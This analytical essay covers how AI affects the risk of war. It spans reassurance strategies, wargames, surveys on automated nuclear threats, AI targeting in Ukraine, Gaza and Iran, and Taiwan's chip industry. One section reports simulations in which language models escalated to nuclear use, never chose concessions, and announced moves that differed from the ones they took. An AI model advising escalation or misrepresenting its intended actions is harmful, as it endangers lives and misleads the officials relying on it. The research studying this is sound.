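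*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. This approach is useful however AI develops. Mueller warns elsewhere that such protection is expensive, that a state must pay for most of it in advance, and that an enemy can look for whatever remains unprotected.

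Brundage would keep force as a last resort, governed by rules. A coalition could threaten a state whose AI posed a clear and imminent danger, for example because the state had removed human oversight from high-risk research. He sees a critical difference between enforcing agreed safety standards and striking a rival out of fear. The difference is real, but the threatened state might not recognise it, especially if its rivals had written the standards.

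### How a leader could reassure its rivals

The leading state could instead try to convince others that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" and examine how the United States might pursue it. They assume only that foreign governments might fear a decisive advantage, whether or not one is possible, and might hold the American state responsible for what its companies build. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated its victories as a sign of American state power.

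A rival could believe an American president's promise of restraint and still be afraid, for two reasons. AI might make the United States so powerful that it no longer cared about the consequences of breaking its word. American intentions might also change, either because a new president took office or because great power changed the people who held it.

Gestures that cost money do little to solve this. Suppose that an aggressive state would gain 100 from dominating its rivals and 10 from leaving them alone. If it spends 5 on a show of goodwill, it would still net 95 from domination and only 5 from leaving them alone. It will be willing to pay for the show because it has even more reason than a peaceful state to avoid being attacked while it is getting stronger.

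A deposit that it loses by breaking its promise works better, because it changes the incentive. In this example the deposit would have to be more than 90, since a deposit of 50 would still leave domination worth 50, against 10 for restraint. Patell and Guest consider such schemes promising but admit that they are almost unprecedented. A sum that looks enormous today might also become trivial if AI made the United States extremely rich.

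The surest promise would be one the United States could not break. Developers could build AI that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty, or limit its dangerous abilities through the hardware it runs on. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and the hardware might take several years to develop. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret data centre running a different system. Even then, an AI that only did scientific research might invent something an army could use.

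Even partial reassurance might prevent an attack, however. Suppose that China sees a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall chance of destruction is 10%. If treaties, diplomacy and public rules for AI systems cut the last of the three figures to 20%, the overall chance falls to 4%. A government that would risk nuclear war to avoid a 10% chance of destruction might not do so to avoid a 4% chance.

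The size of the lead also matters. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up has to trust American restraint only until then. If China is three to seven months behind, that is far easier than trusting the United States indefinitely. Export controls and tighter security could keep China behind for longer, and it would then have to trust American intentions for longer too.

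## What experiments with people and language models show

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival over a lead in AI, so the strategic analyses rest mainly on argument. Experimenters can invent a crisis, change one detail and compare how people respond. If they assign the versions at random, an old quarrel can't explain a difference in the responses, whereas it might explain a link between arms races and wars. But nobody in an experiment risks dying or losing an election. Most experiments also start with a crisis already under way, so they are better evidence of how a clash grows than of why it began.

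A role-playing game about the AI race comes closest to testing the motive for preventive attack. Players usually form four teams, including governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and that the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. People who accept that AI will be this transformative seem to find the preventive motive convincing. But the game assumes it will be, which real leaders might doubt, and players don't face the losses of a real war.

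### Support for robots and support for war

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from 2023, combines a mathematical model with a survey in Russia. In the model, two major powers confront each other over a third country. Autonomous weapons, meaning AI-controlled military robots, can make war more likely by improving a state's chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or raising the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase a US rival's temptation to use force.

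The same technology can also deter. The dissertation advises the United States to use it to improve its chance of winning and to mobilise more cheaply, because this would make its promise to defend the third country more believable. The dissertation gives less priority to reducing the economic cost of the fighting itself.

The survey found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is weak evidence against Jenkins's view that people accept war more readily when they bear less of the burden, because a survey can miss a small effect and Russians may be guarded when a pollster asks them about war. The survey also didn't test most of the model, since a government could attack because robots had improved its odds, even if robots didn't affect public support.

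Voters don't seem likely to stop armies from adopting AI either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. The survey asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved killing and in how much the AI did without a person. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country.

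People who thought AI beneficial and people with hawkish views were more favourable to its military use. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more favourable. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary, which is how it would look to someone in a security dilemma. However, these are attitudes to weapons, and a person can support military AI without wanting to use military force.

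### A lost drone and a lost crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences in response.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, which played American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had just shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Each team had thirty minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that they had lost a plane and its crew of four.

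None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. One of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An army officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams that lost a crew also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

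There were only seven teams, but all three that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey, and they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone. They wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued.

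This is fairly good evidence that replacing crews with machines helps keep a clash small. But drones may not make war less likely overall, because states also send them on missions for which they wouldn't risk a pilot. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes the same trade-off in Lin-Greenberg's later book, in which drone incidents add new steps to the process of escalation.

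Some invented figures show how the two effects might combine. Suppose a state flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival's border, each with a 2% chance of being shot down, and one shootdown in five leads to serious fighting. The state should expect 0.04 serious clashes a year. If it flies sixty drone missions, each with a 5% chance of being shot down, and one shootdown in fifty leads to serious fighting, it should expect 0.06. Each shootdown is then a tenth as likely to lead to serious fighting, but the state should expect more clashes overall. With thirty drone missions, the expected number would be 0.03.

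Human pilots on the ground flew the drones in these games. AI would strengthen both effects if it let armies replace more of their crewed aircraft, but the games did not test how officers would react if a drone opened fire on its own.

### A threat that a computer would carry out

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side could retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, therefore expected people to take a nuclear threat more seriously if it was automatic. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand is a partial precedent. If sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and communication with the leadership was lost, the system would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

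One experiment tested the idea on the British public and on Members of Parliament (MPs). In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch as soon as Russian sensors detect NATO's attack.

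In a first survey of 800 people, those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12 percentage points higher than those who read about an ordinary threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20% compared with 11%). A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat again seemed more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

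The 117 MPs read both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the non-automated one, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. This counts against the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimate when a machine was involved, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive backing down to a machine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

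If automated threats make a target back down, they prevent fighting in that crisis, but they also let the invader keep what it took, which gives it more reason to invade in the first place. An automatic launch system could also start a war that nobody had chosen. The public thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with the automated system, whereas the MPs saw no difference. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compared automated threats with vague ones that did not mention nuclear weapons. The public favoured military spending more and nuclear disarmament less after an automated threat.

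Together, these results suggest that automation would raise the risk of war over many crises, even if it lowered the risk in some. The results probably overstate how well such a threat would work, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove.

### Language models in simulated crises

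Other researchers put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the place of the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which a model played each of eight nations for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation opened with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each nation chose from 27 actions. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common and that violent or nuclear ones were rare, although most models took some.

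Newer models have produced more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three of them against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced a move, which did not have to match the one it chose. The table converts his percentages into counts. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of the game against itself.

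| Model | Sides played | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it through simulated accidents, in which the program replaced a player's move with a more violent one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession, and models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

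GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons one of the six times it played a side without a deadline and all eight times it played a side with one. This resembles the choice of a declining state, which will lose if it waits. But Payne points out that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios might have caused the difference.

The results of a much larger study are less alarming. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a state in 151 situations involving nuclear weapons. They varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences that made the danger sound greater. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations that concerned a crisis or war, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose nuclear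 threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the model alone can't explain the difference. Repetition explains some of it. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on every turn would add up to about 28% over a game. But of the sides GPT-5.2 played, 64% used nuclear weapons. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the studies' designs. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, while Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating in a contest that one side had to win.

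### How much depends on the set-up

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected models to escalate but at first could not get them to. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026) describes a game in which models played two nuclear-armed neighbours with an old border dispute, set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Giving one side extra tactical nuclear weapons changed little. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

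League and Dawson stress that they made only a few runs of each version, so their findings are more a reason to doubt the other results than strong evidence on their own. They also overstate the contrast with Payne. They write that he found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, but in his paper 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.

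Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, arguing that the texts from which models learn contain a great deal about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about backing down. If they are right, a model might give aggressive advice in any crisis, whereas if the cause is the goal a model is given, an adviser with modest instructions might be fairly safe. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, with and without a set goal, could do much to show which explanation is right.

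A model asked the same question repeatedly often changes its answer. When Jensen and colleagues asked models each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The models also chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). This difference may reflect states' nuclear doctrines rather than prejudice. A quarter of the answers that the researchers examined for China referred to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Language may matter too, since Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

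Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested which facts sway a model's decision to invade. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, five scenarios based on recent wars and varied seven details, such as expected deaths and foreign reactions. The model answered on a scale from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade), and its 64,000 answers averaged 35. Strong public support at home added about 26 points and a high chance of victory about 23. Widespread international condemnation subtracted almost 10, and heavy casualties or economic losses had somewhat smaller effects.

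A closing window of opportunity, which greatly alarmed German leaders in 1914, had no reliable effect in most scenarios. That seems to contradict Payne's results with deadlines, but a statement that the window is "closing soon" is much weaker than a rule that the game ends in three turns. Chupilkin also found that two larger models gave the window more weight.

The other models he tested mostly responded to the same facts, but their average answers ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. GPT-4o almost never favored invading, while a smaller model from the same company often leaned toward it. A government could not safely infer how one model would behave from tests of another, or from tests of an earlier version. Every model in these studies is older than the best ones on sale in late 2026.

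It is also unclear whether models are more warlike than people. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne's own study and the one by Jensen and colleagues had no human players for comparison. People may also be rash in war games, because the games encourage them to act and spare them the consequences.

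### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

No government is known to let a chatbot decide whether to go to war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count Russia among the seven, but Schwartz and Horowitz say it has made no such pledge. If people keep that control, the nuclear wars in Payne's games are poor forecasts of real ones.

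But leaders usually choose among options their staffs have prepared. A model that helps write the list can influence the decision, for instance by including a nuclear threat the staff would not have thought of. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest such threats could make them seem normal. Inconsistency is a more immediate problem. For 24% of their crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked only once would see a confident answer and have no reason to suspect that the next might be the opposite.

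The damage this did would depend on whether people questioned the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and check it too little. Stanislav Petrov resisted it during the false alarm of 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next officer in his position might believe the machine. In their experiments, they asked people how to respond to an enemy's automated system, not whether to overrule their own, so the results don't test this fear. Jungherr and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who only supervise an automated system can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. A direct test would give officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues list this kind of work as still to be done.

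Good advice could also prevent wars. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on AI and war concentrates on risks and ethics and neglects how better information might help bargaining. In the formal models, an adviser that corrected two rivals' inflated estimates of their chances would remove one of the obstacles to a deal. Chupilkin's results give some reason to doubt that language models would make this correction. The models he tested took the chance of victory from the prompt rather than estimating it themselves and, with one exception, were more willing to invade when it was high. A general staff that supplied its own optimistic estimate would probably get back a recommendation based on it, and might then treat the recommendation as independent support.

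## What AI has done in the wars where it has been used

Armies have used AI in combat since at least 2017, and on a large scale since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. These wars are better evidence of how AI affects fighting than any simulation. They offer much less evidence about why governments decide to fight or how a small war becomes a larger one.

### Drones and target lists

Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, carries an Nvidia computer module that recognises targets at the end of its flight. By May 2026, Jungherr and colleagues counted autonomous drones and ground robots among the important features of the war. But neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms by that August. Scharre told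 80,000 Hours that people still steered most of the drones remotely, with roughly one pilot per drone.

The evidence from Ukraine is fairly good because Lancets leave wreckage with parts that outsiders can identify. The Avengers figure is weaker. It comes from a Ukrainian deputy defence minister in 2024 and counts flagged targets, and flagging a target is much easier than destroying it.

In Gaza, Israel used AI mainly to recommend targets. Erskine and Miller (2026) note in *Computer says, "war"* that these systems have become notorious. Israeli journalists, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that one of them, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they can see which buildings were bombed, but not what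 the system recommended or which officer approved it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is roughly 400 a day after the first day. In July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list.

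Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that partly credits AI for the pace of the attack's first day. A senior Pentagon official said the strikes also involved Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that, according to Anthropic, an adversary linked to Iran, the weaker side, also used the company's Claude model to try to target American naval forces.

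Most claims about what AI has done in war come from officials, who may want to advertise their technology, and the details needed to check them are secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) traces the Pentagon's Project Maven to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, but the number of strikes Maven assisted is still classified. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia.

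The same problem affects the worst known error of the Iran war. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. Such errors can happen without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

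There is little public evidence about AI in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border, but a drone may have a human pilot or follow a fixed route, so the number of drones is weak evidence of how much AI was used.

### The hope of a short war with few deaths

Scharre doubts that machines will fight each other and spare soldiers, as some people have hoped. He points to the Gatling gun, an early rapid-firing weapon. Its inventor had seen the bloodshed of the American Civil War and thought a gun that did the work of many men would allow smaller armies. Instead, its successors, machine guns, helped kill men in huge numbers in the First World War.

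Ukraine is the best test so far, and the result is discouraging. By June 2026 the full-scale war had lasted as long as the First World War. Outside estimates put total military deaths across both sides in the hundreds of thousands. Drones seem to have slowed the fighting, because neither side can gather troops for an assault without being seen from above. Scharre calls the result a war of suffering, in which each side tries to outlast the other, and he expects people will still have to die before governments agree to stop.

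The war in Ukraine refutes the prediction that an army with many machines will lose few people, but it does not show that drones made the war longer or bloodier than it would otherwise have been. Without drones, Ukraine might have run out of shells and lost, or both armies might have relied on artillery and killed as many people. Pilots still control most of the drones, so the war is a better test of remote-controlled machines than of AI.

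The war in Iran had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members by late August, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. For the United States, this was close to the war with low losses that Latiff and Jenkins warn about, though most of the difference in deaths probably comes from fighting from the air against a weaker enemy. President Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks, but it was still unresolved after nine months.

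AI could also prolong a bombing campaign by supplying targets to an air force that would otherwise run out of them. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the Israeli army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 a day. Cooper's experience suggests a limit, since software can only speed up the search for targets that already exist.

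### Whether AI favours attackers

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, divides warfare into four contests and examines how AI would affect each. The table gives the results as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* summarises them.

| Competition | Direction in which AI shifts it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
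| Quantity against quality | Quantity | Aircraft without pilots are cheaper to build and easier to risk |
| Hiding against finding | Hiding | Decoys and false signals can overwhelm even very good analysis |
| Centralised against decentralised command | Neither extreme | Headquarters and front-line units still know different things |
| Cyber offence against cyber defence | Defence | AI can help programmers write code with fewer flaws |

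The argument for quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Suppose 300 excellent aircraft, each nine times as lethal as a cheap one, meet 950 cheap ones. The excellent force's strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the cheap force's is 950² = 902,500. The cheap force wins with about 300 aircraft left, the square root of the difference between the two strengths.

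The study also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. But the square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, and air forces try to prevent this by fighting from a distance and attacking airfields.

Cheap weapons in large numbers favour whichever side has more factories. They do not inherently favour attackers, since defenders can buy drones too. Both sides can also use mission command, in which senior officers set aims and local units choose how to achieve them.

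It is harder to say whether hiding forces makes war more or less likely. Decoys that make missile launchers harder to find would support Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. But an attacker could use the same decoys to conceal preparations for an invasion. In early 2022 the United States saw the Russian build-up around Ukraine and told its allies what was coming. Better Russian deception might have left them less prepared.

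Safer code improves cyber defence only once it has replaced the old code, and banks and power companies may run old software for decades. Meanwhile, AI can help attackers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage. The two RAND publications can both be right if attackers benefit first and defenders later, the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe found in their models.

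The study gives no strong reason to think that AI favours attackers, and neither do the trench lines in Ukraine, which hardly move. Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises, offers a counterargument that Scharre finds interesting but does not endorse. He argues that defenders often fight harder because they are fighting for their homes, as the Ukrainians did in 2022, and that this advantage would shrink if robots did the fighting on both sides. Even if we knew whether AI favours attack or defence, we would learn little about how often wars start, because the balance between the two has matched the frequency of war poorly in the statistics.

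### Why these wars began

All four wars had political causes that are easy to identify. Russia's leaders wanted control over Ukraine and expected to get it quickly. Many Western analysts, including Scharre, also expected Russia to win within about a month, because they had counted weapons and underestimated Ukrainian morale. That mistake did not depend on AI. The war drove the adoption of AI in Ukraine, most of which arrived after the invasion as both sides looked for ways to break the deadlock.

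Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas attacked it in October 2023. Too much trust in sensors may have made Israel easier to surprise, as Latiff argued, but software that recommends targets had no obvious part in the decision to respond. India struck Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Kashmir. Its first strikes used crewed aircraft, so it was willing to risk pilots.

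The US decision to attack Iran in 2026 is a harder case, because the attack began just over a month after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy in January.

None of the arguments Ynet reports depended on AI. Senior aides and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that he had a rare chance to end its nuclear programme. Trump's intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, warned that killing the supreme leader could bring a harder-line government to power, and that Iran would probably close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American forces. Senior officers warned of casualties and depleted stockpiles, but Trump ordered the attack.

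AI might still have made the attack more tempting by making a devastating first day seem achievable. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and had been surprised when the war went badly. If they believed this before February, the war would be a good example of Latiff's thesis that faith in new weapons helps leaders decide to fight. But Feldstein was speaking nine months into the war, and he was giving his opinion of how leaders think, not reporting what they had said beforehand. Leaders have also expected short wars without any AI.

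By the counterfactual standard, Maven helped cause the war only if Trump would not have attacked Iran without it. The American air force could have bombed Iran with older methods, as it bombed Iraq in 2003, though perhaps with fewer strikes on the first day. No public evidence shows whether relying on older methods would have changed his mind.

### AI in the decision to go to war

In their introduction to a collection of research on this question, Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. The first is automated self-defence, in which a machine automatically responds to an attack and its response may start a war. For example, underwater drones from two navies might react to each other, or a program might retaliate against a cyberattack. The second is decision support, in which a system only makes predictions or recommendations and leaves the choice to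 people.

Automated self-defence already exists on a small scale. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had air defences that can fire without waiting for a person, because missiles arrive too fast. They have rarely fought in this mode. Automated defences have also had accidents, as in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq. Two hostile navies might not forgive such an error the way allies can. Scharre notes that a commander can tell a human crew to defend itself without starting a war and trust it to work out what that means, but he is not sure that a machine would understand the order in the same way.

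Decision support is closer to current practice, since AI already contributes indirectly by sorting the intelligence that leaders receive. Erskine and Miller cite reports that a consultancy, Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems that predict enemy attacks. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to make models available for American national security work. On this basis Erskine and Miller call a more direct role in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable". They give good reasons to expect it but cite no case of a government going to war because of a model's advice.

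VRYAN, a computer system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, shows how such advice could go wrong. It estimated the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the movements of political leaders. Soviet intelligence officers earned credit for sending reports, so they sent many, and much of the data was worthless. Scharre adds that nobody could have tested the estimates properly, because there had been no American surprise attack to compare them with. A modern model would process the reports far better, but it would have the same trouble with bad data and missing examples.

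Erskine and Miller worry more about the people who use such systems. Chatbot answers read as if someone had thought the question through, which may make officials more willing to defer to them. A leader could also use a machine's recommendation to avoid responsibility for an unpopular war, which would make war politically easier even if the recommendation changed nobody's mind.

### How a smaller war could draw in great powers

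*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* examines whether wars that involve at most one great power could lead to war between great powers. It uses four rates: how often such wars occur, how often great powers become involved on opposite sides, how often their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to calm the situation fail. Multiplying the four gives the rate of great-power wars that start this way.

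The paper gives no numbers for these rates, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that five wars start each year, great powers back opposite sides in 20% of them, 10% of those lead to a serious confrontation, and diplomacy fails in 2% of the confrontations. The result is

5 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year,

or one great-power war in 500 years. If AI raised each of the last three rates by half, the result would be 0.00675, or one in about 150 years. But if AI raised involvement and escalation by half and also halved the failures of diplomacy, the result would be 0.00225, almost the same as at the start. Small changes at several steps can add up to a large one, and a single improvement can cancel them.

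AI could plausibly raise or lower the rates. Cheap drones make it easier to arm a client without admitting it, which encourages involvement but may also limit escalation. Russia worked through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and its relations with NATO became much more dangerous when it sent in its own army. An autonomous weapon might attack a great power's ship by mistake. Faked videos could make a crisis harder to calm, though better early warning could help.

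During the Cold War the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts, and none led to a direct war between them. This record is encouraging but not conclusive, because if there were 50 such conflicts and each had a 5.8% chance of causing a superpower war, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The Korean War began as a smaller war and became a great-power war, if China already counted as a great power.

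The paper argues that peace lasted because the superpowers had reliable ways to communicate, hours to make decisions, some distance from their clients' actions and a shared understanding of nuclear limits. AI could weaken the first three by spreading false information, speeding up the fighting and tying patrons more closely to their clients through shared intelligence. The paper expresses more confidence that the risk will rise than about how much, and says the increase from proxy wars may be small.

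Wars can also affect great powers that stay out of them. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange parts and share lessons from the war in Ukraine, and China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Armies elsewhere have shifted spending to autonomous weapons after watching the fighting. The paper calls it "genuinely open" whether this competition makes great-power war more likely, partly because the weapons may help defenders.

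So far there is little sign that AI has widened a war. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones relied on AI when they lost their signal. Russia fired more missiles at Ukraine in response but did not attack NATO. In July 2026 American forces struck Iran again after an attack on a civilian ship, according to ABC15's *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026). Iran said that a warning shot had hit a vessel on an unauthorised route. That shipping dispute could have escalated the same way with 1988 technology.

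India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days, even though they had rival patrons by then. The United States was closer to India and China was closer to Pakistan, but neither joined the fighting.

No two great powers armed with AI have yet fought each other. Iran had nothing comparable to Maven, and in Ukraine the United States supplied weapons and intelligence but did not send its own forces to fight. These wars therefore do not show whether the flash war that Brundage fears could happen. A government that expects its AI to work against another great power as it did against Iran would be relying on evidence from a very different kind of enemy.

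## Taiwan: whether AI chips make an invasion more or less likely

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China to begin, and its factories make most of the world's best AI chips. Some people think the chips make an invasion less likely because a war would do too much harm to everyone, while others think the chips make the island a target.

### A dispute older than the chips

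In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war on the mainland, and the Nationalist government fled to Taiwan. The People's Republic of China has claimed the island ever since but has never governed it.

The dispute has caused three crises that involved the United States. In September 1954 China shelled Jinmen, a small Nationalist-held island near the mainland, and the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan that December. China shelled Jinmen again in August 1958, and American warships escorted the convoys that supplied it. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after the island's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carriers.

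The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of the same year, it supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and maintains the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but it does not promise to fight. American officials call this strategic ambiguity.

All of this happened before Taiwan led the world in chips. In the 1960s its products included umbrellas and Barbie dolls, according to *‘Silicon Shield’*, a podcast episode from the United States Institute of Peace. TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, dates from 1987 and overtook the American company Intel only around 2018. The chips therefore cannot have caused the dispute, and China would presumably claim Taiwan without them.

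The timing also weakens the theory that chips keep the peace. China went almost seventy years without invading before Taiwan had this lead, mainly because it lacked the ships to cross the strait against the US Navy. Anyone who credits the chips with keeping the peace now has to show that this military obstacle is no longer enough to prevent an invasion. The obstacle has certainly shrunk, since China now has more warships than any other country.

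### The silicon shield

AI companies train and run their models on advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). That figure may be slightly out of date. It has circulated since 2021, when an American industry study put Taiwan's share of the most advanced capacity at 92% and South Korea's at 8%. New factories have since opened elsewhere, but Taiwan still makes far more of these chips than any other place.

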